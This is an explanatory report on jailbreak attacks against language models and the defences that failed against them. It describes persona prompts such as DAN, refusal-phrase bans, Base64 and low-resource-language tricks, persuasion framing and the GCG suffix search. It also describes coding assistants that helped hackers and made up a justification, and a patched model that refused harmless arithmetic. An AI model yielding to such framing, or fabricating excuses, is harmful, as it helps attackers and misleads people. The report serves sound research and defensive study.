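# Jailbreak attacks on language models and why the defences against them failed

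## What a jailbreak is and how a defence is tested

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The name comes from the practice of removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. Chatbot users have traded jailbreaks since late 2022, and research on them has grown quickly. A survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) classifies 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences. Later attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that looked strong in the papers that introduced them.

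A common explanation for why jailbreak defences failed is that nobody understood why jailbreaks worked, so each defence treated a symptom. Another possibility is that the people who built the defences tested them badly. A third is that attackers can study a finished defence before choosing an attack, an advantage that better understanding would not necessarily remove. Deciding between these explanations depends on what it means for a defence to "work" or "break", which is much less settled than it appears from the percentages in the literature.

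### How a model learns to refuse, and how users get round it

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, some of which explains how to do harmful things. At that stage, the model will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. Typically, the model first trains on example conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. People or other models then rate its answers, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. The part of this process that teaches the model to decline is called refusal training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *JailMeter* that without it, a model would treat malicious questions "in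 the same manner as benign ones".

Refusal training shifts a model's probabilities so that a refusal becomes the most likely continuation on inputs resembling the training examples. It does not add a rule that the model checks before answering, and it does not reliably erase what the model knows. A jailbreak is an input on which the shift is too weak to make the model refuse.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts from a harmful request P that the model would refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfils P. The judge must compare the reply with P because T may hide the request's purpose by translating it, encoding it or placing it in a story.

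Prompt injection is a different attack from a jailbreak, though the two often occur together. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in a prompt injection a third party plants instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. The model follows those instructions instead of the user's, so the user is usually the victim. Planted text can also carry a jailbreak, so Mia and colleagues separate how an attack reaches the model from what the attacker is trying to do. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, which excludes one that only diverts an assistant from one permitted task to another.

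Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, as the makers of the Dolphin version of the open model Mixtral did. This report doesn't cover that attack because it changes the model instead of the input.

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see. With white-box access, an attacker can see the weights and internal values and use them to calculate which change to the input would push the output in the desired direction. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the outputs, as an ordinary customer does, but can still develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

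Defenders also differ in access. The company that runs a model can read its activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise signs of a harmful exchange in them. A filter is a separate classifier that checks the model's input or output, so it does not need access to the activations. An attacker facing a commercial product may therefore have to get the same message past an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output filter.

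A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a whole class of harmful requests, so the attacker has to find it only once. When researchers jailbroke Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026, the company described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Anthropic has also proposed a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks.

### What counts as a success

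Most papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests answered, not attempts that worked. If a researcher allows many attempts per request and counts the request when any attempt succeeds, the rate rises even though the attack is the same. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392.

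In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with a rival one. For their own, they generated 392 answers per request, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and reported a success rate of 89%. They gave the rival attack a single answer per request, and it reached 31%. To see how much repetition alone could do, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with its output made more random. They got at least one "harmful" answer to 83% of the requests. That figure is partly due to the list of requests, which another team had compiled. The list included a question about how to use adult dating apps, and only one of its ten requests on political activities clearly broke the policy of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

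Researchers must then decide which answers are harmful. Experiments produce thousands of replies, so they use a program to judge them. The crudest programs search for stock phrases of refusal and count every other reply as a success, but a reply that begins by agreeing may contain nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) re-ran a published attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had claimed 43% success against OpenAI's GPT-4, and the published example seemed to show the model starting on instructions for a bomb. The full replies that Souly and colleagues obtained were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

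Their remedy was a judge that gives credit for usefulness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal and a willing reply with no content both score 0. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, phrase-matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones. The new judge was off by 0.01, and the HarmBench judge, published at about the same time, did as well on that measure.

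Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which helps explain the gap. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that rarely refuses, so that any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers in Dolphin. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect using questions with checkable answers. They trained models to refuse mathematics, among other harmless subjects, then jailbroke them, and accuracy in mathematics fell by as much as 92%.

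Judges have improved since 2024, but researchers still disagree about them. Huang and colleagues built JailMeter, which uses several model-driven steps to split a reply into pieces, keep those relevant to the original question, and then decide whether they answer it completely. On 330 replies that contained no open refusal, JailMeter agreed with human labels 97% of the time, while eight earlier judges agreed between 29% and 81% of the time. Even 81% is poor, because about 78% of the replies were failures and a judge that labelled every reply a failure would have scored 78%. One of the eight got that score and found none of the true successes. The StrongREJECT judge scored 81% and found about a quarter of them. JailMeter's 97% should be discounted somewhat, because Huang and colleagues also wrote the labelling rule and all the replies came from one model.

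*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four established judges against more than 6,600 human labels on the replies of four open models under attack. The judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it included only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The labellers also used a different standard, marking a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the content was wrong. Huang and colleagues would call many such replies failed jailbreaks. So part of the disagreement among judges is about what a jailbreak is meant to achieve, which a better classifier can't resolve.

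These errors distort comparisons in a predictable way. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, the judge will on average report

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

where the true positive rate is the share of harmful replies it catches and the false positive rate the share of harmless replies it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues take two systems on which half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Depending on which way the judge errs, one system can show a success rate of 60% and the other 46%. And against a perfect defence, where α is zero, the reported rate is simply the judge's false positive rate. Small differences between published figures deserve little trust, least of all across papers with different judges.

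### The average and the worst case

Suppose a defence is tested on 100 known jailbreak prompts and blocks 99 of them. The average attack success rate is 1%, and the paper reports that the defence stops 99% of attacks. But if the remaining prompt works with any harmful request, an attacker who finds it can use it every time, with a 100% success rate until somebody changes the defence.

The first figure comes from a static test, which runs a fixed list of known attacks. The second is the worst case over the same list, but real attackers can also use attacks that aren't on it. The two figures can differ widely. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most scored below 0.3, and the best scored 0.74. Picking the best jailbreak for each request raised the score to 0.95.

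Researchers cannot run every possible attack, so they approximate the worst case with an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned for the defence being tested. One success is enough to prove that the defence has a weakness, but if the attack fails, the reason may only be that it was a poor attack.

A defence could get a perfect worst-case score by refusing every request, so a fair test also measures its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks. Even a low rate can affect many users. A filter with a 1% false positive rate blocks 10,000 of every million harmless chats. If there are also 100 harmful chats and the filter catches them all, about 99% of the chats it blocks are still harmless. Companies make this trade-off openly. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, which meant blocking some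 prompts that might be benign.

### What image classifiers had already shown

Before chatbots existed, researchers had the same difficulties with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers quickly proposed defences, and three studies describe how they fared.

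In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the detectors they tested, which came from seven papers and were designed to spot altered images. Six did much worse than their makers believed against a strong attack that took no account of the detector. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Once the attack took it into account, every attempt succeeded, with changes to the image only about 10% larger. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detectors relied on traits of the attacks then in use rather than traits intrinsic to adversarial examples.

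In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all said to resist white-box attackers. Seven depended on spoiling the gradient, the calculation that shows an attacker which small change to the pixels will most increase the classifier's error. The classifier could still be made to err, but the usual method of finding those errors no longer worked. Using approximate gradients, the three researchers broke six of the seven completely and one in part. The makers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but such an attack reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The other two defences, which both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, met their own modest claims.

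By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and got round all of them, using only well-known tools and attacks simpler than those in the original tests. The researchers who proposed the defences had often borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

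This record supports the charge of weak testing, but it also shows why defenders who meant to test well could still fail. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed against a detector that used randomness, which still caught 60% of the altered images. They worked out why, rewrote the attack's objective, and reached 98% success. A defender who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly reported that the detector was robust. This whole record was in print two years before the first chatbot jailbreaks. A comparable re-test of twelve defences for language models came in October 2025.

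## 2022 to mid-2023: hand-written jailbreaks and the first explanation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December its users were posting prompts that got round its refusals. They wrote these by hand, tried them out, and passed on the ones that worked. Most of the prompts used one or more of four methods:

- Personas and fiction. The user tells the model to play a character who has no rules, or places the request inside a story. The best-known character is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now".
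- Orders about wording. The user forbids the apologies, warnings and stock phrases that make up a refusal, or dictates an agreeable first line.
- Claims of authority or permission. The user claims to be a researcher, or announces that the model is now in a "developer mode" without restrictions.
- Codes and rare languages. The user writes the request in a cipher, in Base64 (a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits), or in a language with little text online.

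### What users were sharing

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. The people who shared them had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, nearly four in five of which posted only one jailbreak, but 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days.

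The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by shared wording. The earliest large group consisted of DAN and its close variants, which simply repeated that the character need not obey the rules. Later groups combined several methods in one prompt. Some asked for a normal answer followed by a second character's opposite answer, and others described a fictional computer and placed all their instructions inside it. The average jailbreak was about one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt, but longer ones did not reliably succeed more often. Most were close in meaning to the ordinary role-play prompts people use for games and stories, which made them hard to screen out by topic.

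Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and tried them with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, the average success rate was 69%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. The average is hard to interpret because the model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. It rarely refused questions about political lobbying or legal advice. The questions about illegal activity are a better guide because GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of them when asked directly. It answered 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

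### Two proposed causes

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreak prompts work, both of which follow from how developers train models.

One explanation for why jailbreaks work is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that sets them against each other. For example, a user might ask for a harmful answer and tell the model to begin with a cheerful agreement. The model writes the opening because that instruction looks harmless, and training discourages it from refusing harmless instructions. In the text on which the model first trained, a refusal rarely follows a cheerful agreement, so the most likely continuation is now the harmful answer. Banning refusal phrases has a similar effect because it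 makes the usual first words of a refusal less likely, and once the reply has begun another way, the model tends to continue that way.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers a vast range of text, including encoded text and many languages, while its refusal training covers a much smaller and more ordinary set of requests. An attacker can therefore look for inputs that the model understands but was not trained to refuse. For example, GPT-4 learned to read Base64 in its initial training, but its refusal training probably contained few or no harmful requests in Base64, so it can decode such a request and follow it like any other instruction.

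Orders about wording clearly belong under competing objectives. Wei and colleagues put DAN there too, because the prompt gives the model dense instructions and asks it to begin each reply with the character's name. Codes and rare languages belong under mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues did not treat claims of permission as a separate family, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which restates the theory, places appeals to educational or research purposes under competing objectives.

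### The tests on GPT-4 and Claude

Wei and colleagues used the theory to design new attacks and tested 30 methods, including controls and popular prompts from a sharing site. They began with 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic already knew about from their own red-teaming. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. The table gives a selection of their results.

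| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening line | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral opening line (control) | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% |
| Most successful persona prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Most successful combination of simple attacks | 94% | 84% |
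| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The controls are the best evidence for the theory. On GPT-4, replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral one removed most or all of the effect, and so did reversing the rules. If extra instructions merely confused the model, neither change should have made much difference.

Attacks worked much better in combination than alone. To check that the attacks worked beyond the first 32 requests, the researchers tried the best three on 317 more, which they had not seen while designing the attacks. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of the new requests with GPT-4, and another combination succeeded on 89% with Claude.

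There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and every persona attack on it failed. Claude even refused a harmless request when it came inside one of these prompts. But the training did not carry over to other kinds of attack, and for every harmful request, at least one attack still worked.

### Why larger models would not solve it

Wei and colleagues argued that neither problem would go away if developers merely made models larger. For competing objectives, they pointed to the training method of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose approach GPT-4 inherited. In simplified form, it maximises

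reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The reward can favour refusals, but the other two terms keep the model close to one that continues text plausibly. The conflict is in the goal of training itself, so a larger model trained towards the same goal would inherit it.

Mismatched generalisation could get worse as models become more capable, because they understand more kinds of input, any of which refusal training may have missed. When the researchers sent requests in Base64 to the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91% of its replies were unclear and 3% were harmful, because it mostly could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 could follow it, and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The researchers concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a weaker filter that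 cannot read Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

Their own results leave open whether larger models are easier or harder to jailbreak overall. The persona prompt that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 worked on 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 had also gone through more safety training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. They claimed that scale *alone* would not help, and developers have never relied on it alone.

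### Patches and warnings

Companies first responded by blocking the jailbreaks they knew about. Shen and colleagues re-ran their collection on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate was 69% in March and 67% in June, then fell to 10% in November. But the November model still answered 42% of the same restricted questions when asked directly, without a jailbreak. It even refused to add one and one when the sum was placed inside one of the blocked prompts.

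Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard to detect jailbreak prompts. If so, it detected them largely by their wording. The success rate of the best prompt from the large groups had fallen to 48%, but it rose to 86% after a program added typing errors to a tenth of the prompt's words. Attackers generally needed fewer than ten rewrites to exceed the post-patch success rate. A less popular prompt still worked 87% of the time without any changes, presumably because the safeguard did not cover it.

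Others added a warning to the system prompt, the text that a developer places around a user's message. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put a reminder to answer responsibly before and after each message. They reasoned that if a user's instructions could put ChatGPT into an unrestricted "mode", an outer instruction might keep it in a responsible one. The reminder reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT and from 20% to 5% on GPT-4, with little effect on most ordinary language tasks. It relied on a model's existing tendency to refuse, so it helped much less on Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, where the success rate fell only from 87% to 70%.

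The main test used a fixed set of 58 jailbreaks from one website, all of which already worked on undefended ChatGPT. Because 57 of them involved a persona, the test provided very little evidence about attacks that used codes or rare languages. Xie and colleagues did write two adaptive attacks that told the model to ignore the surrounding instructions, and the reminder mostly worked against them. But another multi-step attack included a fake message in which ChatGPT seemed to have already accepted its new role. It still extracted the more common email addresses 80% of the time, compared with 93% without the reminder.

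*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) confirmed that the reminder worked best on familiar prompts. On GPT-3.5, it cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 51% to 36%. Against PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another, it cut the success rate only from 73% to 67%.

Neither response addressed the causes that Wei and colleagues had described. A reminder adds an instruction that favours refusing, but the model's goals still conflict, and the attacker can add instructions too. Blocking a prompt does not teach the model to refuse the same request in another form.

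### How well the theory held up

If mismatched generalisation was real, a plain harmful request should work in any language that a model understood but its refusal training had neglected. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Only 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, and 79% succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. The success rate was much lower in widely used languages, at below 1% in Italian and below 4% in Arabic.

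The same tests included older attacks. Base64 now worked on 0.2% of requests and the agreeable opening on 2.5%, compared with the 34% and 22% that Wei and colleagues had reported for a different set of requests. Yong and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had guarded against those particular attacks. The model still had the underlying weakness, which a free translation tool could exploit. However, their figures count engagement with the request, and when Souly and colleagues re-ran the Scots Gaelic version of this attack, the answers were mostly vacuous.

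The theory also predicts that a code will work only on a model that can read it. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) tested conversations in cipher, and its results support this. Of the additional models it compared, only Claude 2 could hold a conversation in ASCII codes, which represent letters as numbers, and none could do so in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Later attacks again used encrypted prompts, to get past filters.

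Since then, developers seem to have closed much of the language gap. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 47 requests translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, and its highest rate was 17%. In 2023, another team had reported a rate of 83% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. Jailbreaks spread over several messages still worked on these models, but they also worked in English, at rates between 53% and 84%, so language was not the main reason they succeeded.

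The theory is compatible with both the earlier failure and this improvement, since developers can extend refusal training to more languages. One weakness is that it has no measure of how far an input lies from the refusal training. Analysts therefore cannot use it to predict which inputs will get through, though they can attribute almost any successful disguise to mismatched generalisation afterwards. Competing objectives has the same problem, because the theory does not specify how strongly each goal affects the response to a particular prompt. It can explain why an agreeable opening helps, but not why it worked on 22% of requests instead of 5% or 90%.

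The two causes are also hard to separate. Wei and colleagues attributed persona attacks to competing objectives, which they thought were inherent in how developers train models. Yet extra training apparently stopped those attacks on Claude completely, as one would expect if the original refusal training had simply lacked examples of role-play. Base64 attacks worked best when both the request and the reply were encoded. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the start of a reply influences whether the model refuses, the same effect that attacks exploit when they make the model open with an agreeable phrase.

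They acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect because they had no access to the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for particular failures as "insufficiently understood". Researchers later looked for evidence inside the models, including evidence about role-play.

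So the theory was more useful for attack than for defence. Attackers could apply it by looking for neglected kinds of input and combining methods, which was enough to succeed. A defender who accepted it had to cover every kind of input the model could understand, without a list of them.

### Plain framing in 2026

The simplest methods still work on much newer models. In a preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried classic techniques of human persuasion on GPT-4o mini, and compliance rose from 33% to 72%. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026) reports their stricter follow-up experiment on three small reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances. They compared prompts that used a persuasion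 technique with similar prompts that did not.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35% to 51%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a technique, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Appeals to authority raised it from 25% to 35%, and claims of family ties or another shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%. The largest rise, from 47% to 83%, came when the model had first agreed to help with an easier substance. Sometimes a model's written reasoning identified the flattery.

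The overall figures are a poor guide to how often these models help with drug synthesis, because the researchers picked substances that the models refused only some of the time, so that persuasion could have a visible effect. They also warn against ranking the techniques, because results depended heavily on the wording of each prompt. But the comparison between matched prompts is sound, and it shows that social framing alone can change the answer. The researchers suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to authority and familiarity, and that later training rewards them for being cooperative. This explanation is close to competing objectives, although no explicit instruction forces the conflict.

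Real attackers rely on similar methods. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, analysed prompt logs that hackers had left exposed on machines running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the models were closed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Hackers often just claimed to own the target or to have permission, and the model complied. Others described an attack as a hacking contest or part of a bug bounty, which pays people to report security flaws. Some split the work into harmless-looking pieces, stored blanket permissions in files that the assistant read, or used neutral words in place of ones that suggested an attack.

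One operator asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test defences at home. The model began to object when the conversation revealed a network of nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already built the basic tool. In another case, a model told the operator of a bulk email scheme that the messages were close to phishing. When the operator replied that the recipients were former users of the site, the model accepted this without evidence, wrote that "the ethical question evaporates", and made up an explanation for the file names that suggested otherwise.

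The logs came only from hackers careless enough to expose them, and Talos did not report how often models refused, so the logs cannot be used to calculate a success rate. They do include attacks that the two-cause theory explains poorly. A security professional testing their own network may send the same message as a criminal who falsely claims to own it. A model that helps both has not necessarily misread the request or failed to apply its training, because it cannot check who owns the network, and a better account of its internal workings would not change that. Talos described the central difficulty as supporting legitimate security work without helping attackers.

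## Mid-2023 to early 2024: machine-made suffixes and the filters that looked for gibberish

A person has to think of a hand-written jailbreak and try it out. Researchers who attacked image classifiers had automated this kind of work years earlier, using a model's gradient to search for images the model misclassified. In mid-2023, researchers automated the search for chatbot jailbreaks in the same way. The resulting strings looked like nonsense, and several teams built defences that relied on this.

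### Why images were easier to attack than text

Gradients suit images because a program can make a pixel very slightly brighter, recalculate the gradient and repeat. In text, the program must replace one whole token with another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of such a large change.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked three open models that accept pictures as well as text. They started from random images and adjusted the pixels until the model was likely to begin its reply with a chosen abusive phrase. The attack succeeded every time, whereas the best text attack they tried on Vicuna succeeded only 8% of the time, even though they counted any reply containing the phrase as a success. Soon afterwards, *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) showed that an attacker could make such images with access only to the vision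 encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model.

The poor results with text could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks on problems they had already solved by brute force on an older model, GPT-2. The better attack solved 11% of them, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since every problem had a known solution, the low success rates showed that the attacks were weak. The researchers conjectured that a better search would jailbreak text-only models too, and two of them helped publish such a search the following month.

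### How GCG finds a suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that makes the model comply.

The search needs a number to improve. GCG uses

loss = −log p(agreeing first phrase | request + suffix)

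so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search does not specify the harmful content itself, since a request can have many good answers and the attacker may not know any of them. As with the agreeable openings that Wei and colleagues had studied, a model that has started to agree will usually carry on. The target phrase also restates the request. Otherwise the search might find a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless, to which the model would happily agree.

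GCG then repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the gradient, which gives an estimate, for every position in the suffix and every token the model knows, of how much the loss would fall if that token went there.
2. It makes a shortlist of promising tokens for each position and picks a random sample of swaps from these lists.
3. It runs the model on each sampled swap to find the actual loss, and keeps the best one.

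The third step is necessary because the gradient doesn't reliably estimate the effect of changing a whole token. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in much the same way but considered only one position in each round. Given the same number of trial runs, GCG made Vicuna produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

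To find a universal jailbreak, Zou and colleagues added up the loss over 25 requests and searched for one suffix that worked on all of them. They then tried it on 100 requests not used in the search, and it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

### From open models to closed ones

GCG needs white-box access because it uses gradients, so Zou and colleagues ran the search on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then pasted the suffix into closed models. They tested this on 388 requests.

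| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request with an order to open agreeably | 6% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request with one GCG suffix | 47% | 29% | 38% | 2% | 36% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 87% | 47% | 48% | 2% | 66% |

The third row is a better guide to what a single suffix could do, because the last row gives the attacker four chances per request and PaLM 2 had eight chances to answer each prompt. Even so, an attacker without access to GPT-3.5's weights could jailbreak it on almost half the requests by pasting in one string.

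Zou and colleagues did not know exactly why suffixes transferred. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have shared some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. That would help explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable, but it doesn't obviously explain why the suffixes worked on Claude Instant or PaLM 2. Transfer got worse if the search ran for too long, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specific to the open models. The researchers told the companies before publishing and expected the strings in the paper to stop working, but anyone able to run the search could still look for new ones.

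### What defenders inferred

A typical GCG suffix is a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. It is improbable as text, it often stops working if somebody changes a few characters, and it sits in one block after the request. Defences could exploit these traits by looking for improbable text, altering the prompt to break the suffix, or deleting the end of the prompt and examining what was left.

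But the traits came from the search method, because GCG's loss did not reward readability. Zou and colleagues noticed that some suffixes still contained intelligible fragments, including an instruction to restate the request with a word of agreement in front. The search had partly reproduced a trick that people were already using in plain English. This suggested that the opening words of the reply were the weak point, which researchers confirmed in 2024, but most of the first defences checked only the prompt.

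### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as though the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If a request has sixty such tokens and a suffix adds twenty with a probability of 0.0001 each, the perplexity rises from 10 to about 56, and a filter with a threshold of, say, 30 would catch it.

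An attacker can hide the same suffix in a longer prompt. With 980 ordinary tokens instead of sixty, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 11.5. The usual remedy is to calculate perplexity over a short sliding window. A ten-token window that falls inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, however much ordinary text surrounds it.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) proposed a perplexity filter in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, a month after GCG appeared. They found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). A simple threshold also flagged harmless prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length. Length helps because harmless prompts with high perplexity are often very short, while jailbreaks tend to be long, as *PAPILLON* (2024)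 explains.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested plain and windowed perplexity filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among a list of harmful requests without suffixes, so the filters let all of those requests through for the model to refuse and only had to detect the suffix. Across five open models, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one.

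The filters also blocked harmless requests, an average of 6% for the plain filter and 9% for the windowed one. The windowed filter's rate ranged from about 2% to 16%, depending on which model calculated the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one in ten ordinary requests, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that legitimate text such as code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity.

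Jain and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack by changing GCG's loss to reward low perplexity as well as a reply that agrees to the request. Achieving both was difficult. With the best balance they found, nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from twenty tokens to ten raised the jailbreak success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of prompts that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. The filter made GCG much less effective, but didn't completely stop an attack adapted to it.

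### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the protected model saw it. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but is unlikely to reproduce a string of nonsense token for token. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for plain harmful requests with no suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for plain requests. Paraphrasing could do little for a model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Alpaca, another open model, answered 95% of the plain requests, and GCG's success rate on it fell only from 96% to 88%.

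Paraphrasing reduced the quality of the models' answers to harmless requests by roughly 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues also found a string that made Llama 2, used as the paraphraser, return a chosen ten-token adversarial sequence exactly, so the protected model would still receive it. They demonstrated this once, with white-box access, and expected the attack to be harder against an unknown paraphraser.

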